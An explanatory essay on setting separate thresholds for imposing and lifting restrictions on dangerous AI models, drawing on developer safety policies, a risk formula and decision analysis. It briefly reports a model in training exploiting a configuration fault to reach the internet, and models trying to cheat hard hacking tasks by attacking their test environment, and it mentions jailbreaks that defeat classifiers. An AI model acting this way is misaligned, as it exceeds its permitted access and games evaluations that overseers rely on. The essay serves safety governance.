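# Separate thresholds for imposing and lifting restrictions on dangerous AI models

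## What it means to set separate thresholds for imposing and lifting

A thermostat that controls an air conditioner usually has two switching points. To hold a room near 25 °C, it might start the compressor when the temperature rises above 26 °C and stop it when the temperature falls below 24 °C. In between, it leaves the compressor as it was. A thermostat with a single switching point at 25 °C would start and stop the compressor every few minutes, because a draught or a small sensor error is enough to move the reading past that point. With two switching points, you can't tell from a reading of 25 °C whether the compressor is running, because that depends on whether the room was last above 26 °C or below 24 °C. Engineers call this dependence on the earlier state hysteresis.

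The same design can govern restrictions on dangerous AI models. A restriction is any limit on training, releasing or using a model, from blocking some requests to withdrawing the model altogether. The rule works as follows:

- If assessed risk is above the imposing threshold, U, the restriction goes on.
- If assessed risk is below the lifting threshold, L, which is lower than U, the restriction comes off.
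- In the gap between L and U nothing changes. A restricted model stays restricted and an unrestricted one stays unrestricted.

Suppose that the threshold for imposing a restriction, U, is 10 and the threshold for lifting it, L, is 4 on some scale of expected harm, and that seven successive reviews put the risk at 6, 11, 8, 5, 7, 3 and 6. The restriction is imposed at the second review and lifted at the sixth. A single threshold at 6.5 would have changed the model's status four times instead of twice. But with two thresholds, the model is restricted at the fourth review, when the risk is 5, and unrestricted at the seventh, when the risk is 6. Anyone who writes such a rule must be able to defend that result.

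A thermostat stops the compressor when the room is cool, even though the room is cool only because the compressor has been running. This does no harm, because the compressor starts again when the room warms up. A rule for AI models should not work this way, since it would then lift a restriction because the restriction had succeeded. The number to compare with L is therefore the risk if lifted, meaning the harm to expect once the restriction is gone, rather than the harm observed while it is in force.

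### How a model comes under restriction

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers those policies most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Most of the policies address them with if-then commitments. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse, theft or unintended action harder. In the primer's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that he has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get that advice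 and that terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal the model.

A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the "then". A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This comparison makes the threshold a test of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do without it. In *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, OpenAI for the first time placed a model at Critical, the level above High, because Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

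Once a model has crossed a threshold, the most common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic trained its classifiers on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and runs them in real time on what users send and what the model returns. Classifiers also block some harmless questions, which are called false positives. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a developer chooses to block to miss fewer harmful ones, and narrowing it partially lifts the restriction.

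A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions and so let an attacker extract a whole chain of instructions. Its classifiers are not meant to block a single, commonly available fact, such as the formula of a nerve agent. Anthropic expects people to find new jailbreaks and plans to retrain the classifiers as they do. New jailbreaks can therefore raise a model's assessed risk after release, even if the model has not changed.

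### Kinds of restriction, and the one step that nobody can take back

Restrictions differ in how easily they come off, and also in how much re-imposition (putting a lifted restriction back) can still achieve.

| Restriction | What it involves | Lifting it | Re-imposing it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking types of request | Filtering out, say, questions about pathogens | Quick: narrow the filter or switch it off | Quick, but users keep the answers they already have |
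| Limiting users | Admitting only vetted people or organisations | Quick: admit more | Quick, but users keep what they have learned or built |
| Limiting places | Closing access from some countries or sites | Quick | Possible, though users can disguise where they are |
| Delaying release | Keeping a finished model in-house | Quick, but the lost months do not come back | Only by withdrawing the model |
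| Withdrawing a model | Taking a released model offline | Quick if the developer still has the model; customers may have left | Possible, at the price of a second disruption |
| Pausing training | Stopping a run at a saved point | Quick: resume from that point | Possible, but the newer version exists unless the developer deletes it |

Governments as well as developers can impose such limits, as the United States did in June 2026 with its controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two of the rows also have less strict forms. Trusted access means fewer safeguards for users whose identity and purpose have been checked. Anthropic (2026) describes plans to vet partners for their trustworthiness and the benefit of their planned work. Staged release means widening access in steps, with a decision before each.

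Every entry in the last column assumes that the developer still controls the model. Publishing the weights ends that control. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, without the classifiers on the developer's servers. The model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests does travel with the weights, but the Carnegie Endowment primer points out that anyone who has them may be able to undo it, so even safeguards that resist every jailbreak would fail. METR says that deployment safeguards in general work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. The developer can't recall published copies, even if it deletes the download page. A model with published weights therefore has no working L, and its restrictions can't be re-imposed. The developer makes only one decision, to publish, and needs evidence strong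 enough to justify it permanently.

Theft has the same effect, so the policies treat security as part of the same problem. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that copying out such a large file takes long enough that someone may notice. A restriction can be irreversible too. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required it to delete the weights of a model it could not secure, and only a new training run could have undone that.

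### Three asymmetries

People who say that restrictions should be "easier to impose than to lift" may mean any of three things.

They may mean the level of risk, as in the rule with U and L, where the risk has to fall below the level that started a restriction before the restriction ends. A fixed rule cannot put L above U, because any reading between them would then require imposing and lifting at once. Restrictions do still end at a risk as high as the one that started them, or higher, when the reason for lifting them is something other than lower risk. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits to delaying a highly capable model as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, so a rival's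 progress could end the delay even if the danger from the model has not changed. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a related clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk does not increase.

Separate thresholds may mean different burdens of proof, so that suspicion is enough to impose a restriction but lifting it requires showing that it isn't needed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 protections and said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It added that it "may remove or adjust" them if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

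A rule can impose stronger safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous capability and still have only one threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the lighter protections only for a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability threshold. In a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commenter writing as a member of the company's staff explained the idea as a "yellow line": stronger safeguards should start where testers can no longer rule out the dangerous capability, which is some way below the capability itself. If the safeguards end as soon as testers can rule it out again, the same test applies to imposing and lifting them, so there is no gap between the two points and no hysteresis.

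The two thresholds differ only if lifting a restriction takes stronger evidence of safety than would have been enough to avoid it. For example, a regulator might care about a single level of risk, 10. She restricts a model when she sees at least a one-in-five chance that its risk is above 10, and lifts the restriction only when that chance is below one in twenty. Better testing can end this restriction even if her best estimate of the risk stays the same, because it narrows the uncertainty. Under a rule that compares best estimates with U and L, better testing can end a restriction only if the estimate falls. This difference matters a lot to a developer deciding whether to spend money on more tests or on better safeguards.

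A law could also put the burden of proof on the regulator, requiring her to prove that a model is dangerous before she restricts it and letting the restriction lapse after ninety days unless she proves it again. The EU AI Act has one test for designating a model as a systemic risk and another for reconsidering the designation.

Finally, they may mean speed, with the restriction imposed in a day and lifted in steps. OpenAI's recent practice looks like this. On 20 September 2026 a model in training used a configuration fault to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account, says the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, and later built a control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. Moving a model towards release takes longer. In *Managing frontier AI risk*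 (2026), OpenAI describes three stages, from sealed-off research through use by its own employees to release, and requires a safety review before a model enters the next one. A developer could impose restrictions quickly and lift them slowly while using the same level of risk and the same standard of proof for both decisions.

Imposing a restriction can also be slower than lifting it, as is often true of technical safeguards. A good classifier can be switched off in a moment but takes months to build. Anthropic said it introduced protections early for Claude Opus 4 partly so that it could develop, test and refine them before it needed them.

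### The way down in developers' policies

Developers have written far more about imposing safeguards than about lifting them. METR's comparison of the twelve policies, as they stood in December 2025, supports this, although METR does not draw the contrast itself. It covers nine common elements, none of which concerns the conditions for relaxing a safeguard. Nine policies have capability thresholds, all twelve have safeguards for deployment, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. The remaining elements are the security of weights, how thoroughly and how often to test, accountability, and updates to the policy. METR was looking for what the policies share, so it could have left out a clause that only one company wrote, but it would have included a common practice.

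The passages that METR quotes include some conditions for ending a halt. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could restore a withdrawn model once it met the stricter standard, and Amazon and Microsoft would hold a model back until safeguards matched the risk. These conditions let safeguards replace a halt, but the passages contain little about when the safeguards themselves may be lifted. Microsoft acknowledges that advances in testing and protection may "remove the need for existing requirements". Magic, a company that builds coding models, may raise its threshold, with board approval and outside advice, if public evidence shows that more capable models can spread safely. Neither company specifies a test for deciding this.

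Part of the reason is the if-then form. A rule that says "if X, then Y" doesn't specify what happens to Y once X no longer holds, and the people who wrote these policies were mostly thinking about models that would grow more capable. The omission can also carry over into law, because legislators have borrowed from the policies. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that such frameworks helped lay the groundwork for.

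Both of the best-known policies have changed since METR made its comparison. In version 3.0, Anthropic committed to keep "equally or more robust measures over time" against the production of known chemical and biological weapons, so those measures can be strengthened but not weakened. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later proposed industry-wide limits on superintelligence that could, in principle, be tightened or loosened. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the limits could be adjusted as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques improves, but does not specify how much confidence would be needed or who would judge it.

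## Choosing the measure of risk and the threshold for imposing

A rule with two thresholds needs a number that can fall. Developers' policies mostly rely on capability, and the measured capability of a finished model seldom falls and often rises, because testers write better prompts, connect the model to better tools or give it more time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who scored twelve companies' policies for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps) can make new safeguards necessary even if the model stays the same.

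Suppose a regulator restricts a model because it scores 70 on a test of laboratory skills, and promises to lift the restriction when the score drops below 60. Two years later the same model will still score 70, or perhaps 75 with better tools, so the restriction stays even if vaccines, screening of DNA orders and the model's own safeguards have improved. The regulator could end it only by finding that the first test had overstated the model's ability, or by approving a retrained version, which is a different model.

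Many capability thresholds test marginal risk, which can shrink as other tools improve if the baseline includes those tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both prevent this by fixing the baseline in the past. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model with the tools of 2021. In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic compares a model's help with novel chemical and biological weapons to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops each new release from making the next one look harmless, but improvements in other tools then never bring a model back under the threshold.

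### A chain that can fall

A better measure is the risk if lifted, counted over a year of use. For deliberate misuse, it is the product of four quantities:

R = N × f × Δp × H

- N is the number of serious attempts per year by people who would use the model.
- f is the chance that the safeguards fail, so that an attacker gets the help he wants.
- Δp is how much that help adds to his chance of success.
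- H is the harm that a successful attack does.

Of these, only Δp depends directly on the model's capability. All the numbers in the following example are invented. The restriction limits a model to vetted users, and both columns give the risk of opening it to everyone.

| Link | When the restriction starts | A year later | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10 attempts a year | 10 attempts a year | Nothing |
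| f | 0.30 | 0.06 | The developer retrained its classifiers on new jailbreaks |
| Δp | 0.01 | 0.01 | Nothing: it is the same model |
| H | 1,000 deaths | 500 deaths | Hospitals stocked a treatment |
| R | 30 deaths a year | 3 deaths a year | |

If the threshold for imposing the restriction (U) is 10 and the threshold for lifting it (L) is 4, the regulator imposes the restriction when the risk is 30 and can lift it when the risk falls to 3, even though the model is as capable as before.

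She can't remove the classifiers on the same evidence. If the developer switched them off, only the model's trained refusals would remain to stop an attacker, and f might be 0.8. The risk would be 10 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 500, or 40 deaths a year, which is more than when the restriction began. The chain produces a different estimate for each restriction, so anyone using it has to decide first which restriction she is considering removing.

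A fivefold fall in f within a year is plausible. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. This compares two models rather than one model at two dates, it covers only one layer of protection, and OpenAI chose the attacks. Astra was also better at hacking, so Δp rose while f fell, and we can't tell from the refusal rates alone which effect was larger.

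The links also affect each other. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions jailbreaks that get past the safeguards but leave the model much less capable, so an attacker who uses one gains less than tests of the unguarded model suggest. Testers should therefore measure Δp on the model as the attacker would get it. N can rise once a restriction ends, because a model that anyone can use attracts people who would not have bothered to steal one. The estimate should therefore use the number of attempts expected after lifting, which may be well above the number seen so far.

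For a model that acts without authorisation, the chain starts with the number of occasions on which the model could do damage, rather than the number of attempts by attackers. The next links are the chance that the model tries, the chance that monitoring misses it, and the harm that follows. OpenAI measured the chance that a model tries by giving models very hard hacking tasks and leaving a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Here too the more capable model had the lower figure, at least in a simulation that OpenAI designed.

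The product R doesn't distinguish frequent small disasters from rare large ones. Thirty expected deaths a year could mean thirty separate poisonings or a 3% annual chance of one attack that kills a thousand people, and a society may reasonably fear the second more. Regulators who care about this difference set a separate limit on how often each size of disaster may happen, with lower limits for larger disasters.

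A yearly limit on risk fits the way companies plan, but developing a biological weapon may take several years. A rule that counts only deaths within twelve months would miss most of the harm from such weapons. The rule should instead count attempts that begin within the year and all the harm they eventually cause.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A limit on R is a risk threshold, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. One of their examples is that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

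The case for such limits is that they apply directly to the harm. A regulator can state cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and hold both to the same standard. Capability thresholds chosen separately for each field may allow far more risk in one than in the other. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable.

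Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now, and to use risk thresholds to set those. If U is 10 deaths a year, N is 10 attempts and H is 1,000 deaths, then by the chain a model without any working safeguards (f = 1) reaches U when Δp is 10 ÷ (10 × 1 × 1,000), or 0.001. The capability threshold is then whatever ability adds a tenth of a percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, and testers can look for that ability without re-estimating the other quantities. The standard for safeguards can be calculated the same way. For the model in the table, whose Δp is 0.01, the chance that the safeguards fail has to stay below 10 ÷ (10 × 0.01 × 1,000), or 0.1.

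A capability threshold derived this way goes out of date. If H halves, the permissible Δp doubles, and a company that keeps its old threshold applies a stricter standard than the one it chose.

In practice, companies rarely start from a stated level of risk. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, because the thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. OpenAI's framework does define severe harm, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves how likely such harm may be to judgement.

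#### Can anyone estimate these risks?

Koessler and colleagues consider this the main objection to risk thresholds, and it is serious. There have been few incidents to learn from, so the estimates come from models and expert opinion, and rare disasters are hard to predict in any industry. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might want to misuse them. Multiplying the estimates also compounds their errors. If the estimate for each of the four links could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of 81, or by about nine if the errors are independent and partly cancel. Even in the second case, if the estimate is 3 deaths a year, the true figure could be 27, which is well above U.

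A company also benefits from low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work, so that different people estimate how much a model helps with thinking of a biological weapon, acquiring the agent, producing it in quantity, preparing it and releasing it. Someone who judges only one step can't easily steer the total. Regulators can also check the estimates or insist on outside assessors. Both measures help against bias, but they do little about ignorance, because even honest assessors are still guessing.

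Companies use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds, but this doesn't avoid the problem of judging risk. A company that picks a capability threshold has judged that the risk below it is tolerable, whether or not it writes down a number. Capability tests also have limitations. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. On average, they gave a score of 1.23 to the statement that a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate. They agreed almost as strongly (1.21) that the limitations of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate.

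A decision to lift also needs less than a full estimate of the risk. In the table, the regulator could be badly wrong about N and Δp and still be right that the risk has fallen tenfold, because neither has changed and both cancel when she divides one column by the other. She needs good evidence only about the links that changed. But the ratio doesn't show how high the risk was to begin with. If it was really 300 deaths a year rather than 30, a tenfold fall leaves it at 30, and she should keep the restriction.

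This suggests using a capability test to decide whether to impose restrictions, since it is quick and needs few assumptions. The chain suits the decision to lift them, when there is more time and the facts that have changed are mostly about safeguards and the world. Both measures have to refer to the same scale of harm, though, or U and L can't be compared.

Even then, the result should probably not automatically decide whether to impose a restriction. Schuett and colleagues found clear support for letting risk thresholds inform the decision to release a model (1.22), but an average of 0.00 on whether crossing one should trigger a strict rule such as a ban on release. The statement that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold scored 1.44. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so their survey may overstate support for them. Respondents also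 answered before any of the restrictions of 2025 and 2026.

### How high to set U

Most regulators in other industries seem to have copied their acceptable level of risk from another regulator. Some looked instead at the risks that people accept in daily life, such as driving, and a few compared costs with benefits. Weighing the benefits lost by restricting a safe model against the harm that could come from leaving a dangerous one unrestricted is a form of cost-benefit comparison. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the likelihood that regulators accept ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, according to a survey of industries that Koessler and colleagues cite.

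By these standards, the invented U of 10 deaths a year is very lax. It would permit a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, a hundred times the level that British regulators call unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. Anyone who starts with a capability threshold that seems comfortable and works backwards to the risk it implies may also find that risk surprisingly high.

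Many industries already use two risk thresholds, but for a different purpose. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Under the usual form of this scheme, an operator whose risk lies between the two must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Unlike the gap between U and L, this range has no hysteresis, so a plant at one in 100,000 has the same duties whether its risk has been rising or falling.

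U should also depend on what the restriction does. A classifier that blocks a narrow set of questions about pathogens doesn't affect most users, so a developer can switch it on when the risk from the model is still low. Withdrawing a model deprives every user of it and calls for a higher U. A single threshold for imposing all restrictions would be too high for the classifier or too low for withdrawal.

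### Claude Opus 4: restricting on doubt

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 illustrates a low threshold for imposing a low-burden restriction. The capability at issue was significantly helping people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, doubt about whether the model had this capability was enough to require the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

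The decision began with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic judged far enough below the threshold that the lighter ASL-2 safeguards were sufficient. But Anthropic noticed some improvement on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons, and decided in advance to protect its next top model more strongly. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic evaluated alongside Opus 4, improved less and did not approach the threshold.

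None of this showed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. The test results all concerned Δp, and only indirectly, because the tests used substitutes for the real work. When Anthropic applied the safeguards, it published no estimate of the number of attackers, the likely harm or the overall risk, and it withheld details of the attacks it worried about to avoid encouraging them.

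That was reasonable for this restriction. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic expected their mistakes to affect a narrow range of traffic. Anthropic also pointed out that judging a model takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold. Requiring proof first would therefore cause the longest delays for the models that most need a decision.

Anthropic was less specific about returning Opus 4 to ASL-2. It set no date for the decision and did not describe the evidence that would settle it. When a model is near the threshold, it is hard to tell which side it is on, so the uncertainty that justified the restriction could also keep it in place indefinitely.

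The changelog of Anthropic's policy, which runs to July 2026, records no return of Opus 4 to ASL-2, though it lists changes to the policy and would not necessarily mention a decision about one model. The policy itself has moved away from lifting restrictions, with the promise not to weaken the measures against known chemical and biological weapons. That promise covers only models that can give significant help with such weapons, so the policy would still allow Anthropic to return Opus 4 to ASL-2, as it could in 2025, if the model turned out to lack that ability. But once newer models needed the same classifiers, Anthropic would probably have gained very little from a long investigation of an older one.

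### OpenAI's ratings, from High to Critical

OpenAI has also restricted models based on ratings that it did not claim to have proved. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology in July 2025, and the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. A company can "treat" a model as High without finding that it is. By August 2026, OpenAI no longer expressed this doubt about later models. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol as a model that the company had evaluated and "assessed at the High" threshold, and by then it made little practical difference whether GPT-5.3-Codex had really been High.

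Astra went through the same sequence one level up, and much faster. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August and released the model on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

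| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's rating of Astra | What OpenAI restricted or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Kept many Astra workloads paused and its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | May be Critical | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
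| 3 September | Critical | Released the model, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work |

The restrictions were lifted even as the rating rose. This follows from the chain, because capability alone does not determine whether restrictions apply.

All the evidence for the higher rating concerned what Astra could do. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a web page file.

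The evidence for release concerned the other links. Besides the higher refusal rate and the clean result on the cheating test, OpenAI cited monitoring that can stop a suspicious task while it is running, and stricter rules for accounts it considers high-risk. *Path to Astra* gives results for several of these safeguards but no estimate of the risk that remains with all of them in place. An outsider can see that f has probably fallen, but not whether it has fallen enough to offset the rise in Δp, a judgement OpenAI made itself.

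A rule that uses the wording "cannot rule out" should also specify whether a model that may have reached the threshold faces the same restriction as one that has. Otherwise, the developer will decide that under pressure, in the week when the results arrive. Under the 2025 framework, if a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified matching safeguards and security controls. On 7 August, when OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical, it paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. A milder response to suspicion can be defended, since suspicion is more often wrong than a confirmed finding.

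### What happens to a rating afterwards

Anthropic's version 3.4 contains no rule for lowering a rating. The closest provisions cover Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic commits either to keep safeguards as a Risk Report describes them or to report the change. It also commits to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

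This allows some loosening, but it limits the size of each change rather than the level of risk. Ten changes could each raise the risk by 8% without any of them looking significant, yet together they would more than double it (1.08^10 ≈ 2.2). Comparing the total risk with a fixed L each time would catch this.

The Risk Reports also measure the risk left over after safeguards. That measure is suitable for judging the current arrangement, but deciding whether to remove a safeguard requires knowing the risk if it is lifted. In the invented example, a report of this kind would put the risk at 3 deaths a year with the classifiers running and would not include the 40 expected without them.

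The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows existing safety assessments to be re-evaluated if new data appears, so a rating can move down as well as up. As The Decoder describes it, though, the rule doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to lower a rating.

Companies have more often loosened a requirement by changing the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this without any model having become less capable. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own with a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It explained that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, would not require ASL-3. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025 and, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, now handles it through other means, such as limits on political campaigning.

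Changes like these can be justified, because the first version of a threshold is often a guess, but they can also be a way to escape a rule that has become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear justification. They note that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or backing away from it unless the company publishes a log of changes with reasons. Anthropic's entry for 2024 gives a reason but not the analysis behind it.

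Rule drafters can make the later decision about lifting a restriction much easier by requiring a short record on the day it starts. The record should give an estimate for each link in the chain, the evidence for each estimate, and the link that caused the alarm. For Claude Opus 4, it would have shown that the doubt was about Δp, so better tests could have settled it. For Astra, it would have shown a high Δp that further testing was unlikely to lower, so the case for lifting would have had to rest on the safeguards.

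## Setting the threshold for lifting

After choosing U, a regulator has to decide whether to set L below it. Sometimes the two should be equal. Suppose she can restrict a model and release it again as often as she likes without expense or disruption, and neither decision has effects that outlast it. The model's current status then doesn't affect what she should do next, so two models with the same risk should get the same treatment, and one threshold is enough.

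### A single threshold already makes lifting harder

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C the yearly cost of restricting a safe model, and H the yearly cost of leaving a dangerous one unrestricted. (In the chain of the previous section, H was the harm from one successful attack. Here it covers everything that goes wrong in a year.) Restricting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and not restricting has an expected cost of p × H. Restricting is therefore cheaper when

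p > C / (C + H)

If C is 1 and H is 99, the threshold is 1%. A suspicion of just over 1% is enough to impose the restriction, and the regulator can lift it only when she is more than 99% confident that the model is safe.

This is the unequal burden of proof that many people mean when they say restrictions should be easier to impose than to lift, and it doesn't require a gap between the two thresholds. A model is restricted at 1.1% and unrestricted at 0.9%, whether or not it was restricted last year. Anthropic's decision to protect Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the protection was needed is consistent with a single low threshold of this kind, as is the difficulty of ever removing that protection.

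The formula also helps to find rules that contradict themselves. The regulator in the first section restricted a model at a 20% chance of danger and lifted the restriction below 5%. The first threshold is right if H is four times C, and the second is right if H is nineteen times C. Unless she has a reason other than caution for the lower figure, she should use 5% for both decisions.

Nobody knows H to within a factor of ten, and the threshold is almost inversely proportional to H. Raising H from 99 to 990 lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.1%. A disagreement about H can therefore matter more than the choice between one threshold and two.

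The same reasoning applies when risk is measured as expected harm. If a restriction harms society as much as seven deaths a year would, the break-even point is seven expected deaths a year without the restriction. The regulator should restrict the model when the risk is above that point and lift the restriction when it is below.

### Noisy readings

The usual argument for a gap, as with the thermostat, is that measurements are unreliable. Suppose the regulator wants to restrict a model whenever its true risk is above 1, and each review measures that risk with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 0.2. With a single threshold at 1, a model whose true risk is 1.2 goes unrestricted whenever the reading is more than one standard deviation too low, which happens in 16% of reviews.

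Now suppose she leaves a gap between the thresholds, with U at 1 and L at 0.7. If the true risk is 1.2, an unrestricted model has an 84% chance of being restricted at the next review. A restricted model has a 0.6% chance of having its restrictions lifted, because the reading would have to be two and a half standard deviations too low. In the long run, restrictions are imposed as often as they are lifted, so the model is unrestricted for 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.841), or 0.7%, of the time. If the true risk is 0.8, an unrestricted model has a 16% chance of being restricted and a restricted one has a 31% chance of having its restrictions lifted, so the model is needlessly restricted for 0.159 ÷ (0.159 + 0.309), or 34%, of the time.

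The table compares this rule with others. Under any rule that uses an average, the regulator decides only after every fourth review, based on the mean of the last four readings.

| Rule | Unrestricted at a true risk of 1.2 | Restricted at a true risk of 0.8 | Reviews that change the status, at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 1 | 16% | 16% | 27% |
| Gap, U = 1 and L = 0.7 | 0.7% | 34% | 21% |
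| One threshold at 0.7 | 0.6% | 69% | 43% |
| Average of four, one threshold at 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Average of four, one threshold at 0.9 | 0.1% | 16% | 6.7% |

Compared with the single threshold at 1, the gap nearly eliminates the mistake of leaving a dangerous model unrestricted but doubles the mistake of restricting a safe one. The gap is better if the model is as likely to be at 1.2 as at 0.8 and leaving a dangerous model unrestricted is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as restricting a safe one. Lowering the single threshold to 0.7 gives almost the same protection as the gap but causes twice as much needless restriction.

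The gap adds little stability in this example. At a true risk of 0.8, the status still changes at 21% of reviews, because L is only half a standard deviation from that value. An L of 0.4 would reduce that to 4%, but the model would be needlessly restricted 87% of the time.

Averaging against a threshold of 0.9 does better than the gap rule in every column, but it is slower. If the true risk jumps from 0.8 to 1.2, the gap rule has an 84% chance of detecting it at the next review, whereas a regulator who averages may have to wait for four reviews, which is a year if they are quarterly. She could also impose restrictions after a single reading above 1 and lift them only if the next four average less than 1. This gives 0.7% and 39%, much like the gap rule, but uses only one threshold. Sequential tests, in which the regulator decides after each reading whether to collect another, extend this idea.

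Noise alone is a weak reason for having two thresholds. A gap between them makes the model's status a crude record that some earlier reading was high. An estimate that combines all the earlier readings is a better record. *Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests* (Cohen, Henckel and colleagues, 2018) considers someone who tracks a hidden quantity and incurs a penalty each time she changes the value she acts on. Without that penalty, she should always act on her latest estimate, however noisy the individual observations are.

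All this assumes that the errors are independent, but tests of AI models often miss the same things. Suppose every reading is 0.3 too low because the testers don't know how to get the model to perform at its best. A model with a true risk of 1.2 then gives readings around 0.9. With a single threshold at 1, it goes unrestricted 69% of the time. Averaging raises this to 84%, because it removes the random errors that would occasionally have pushed a reading above the threshold. With a gap between the two thresholds, the figure is 34%. A regulator who suspects that her tests share an error like this has a better reason to set a low L than one who only finds them noisy, although correcting the tests would be better still.

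### What each change costs

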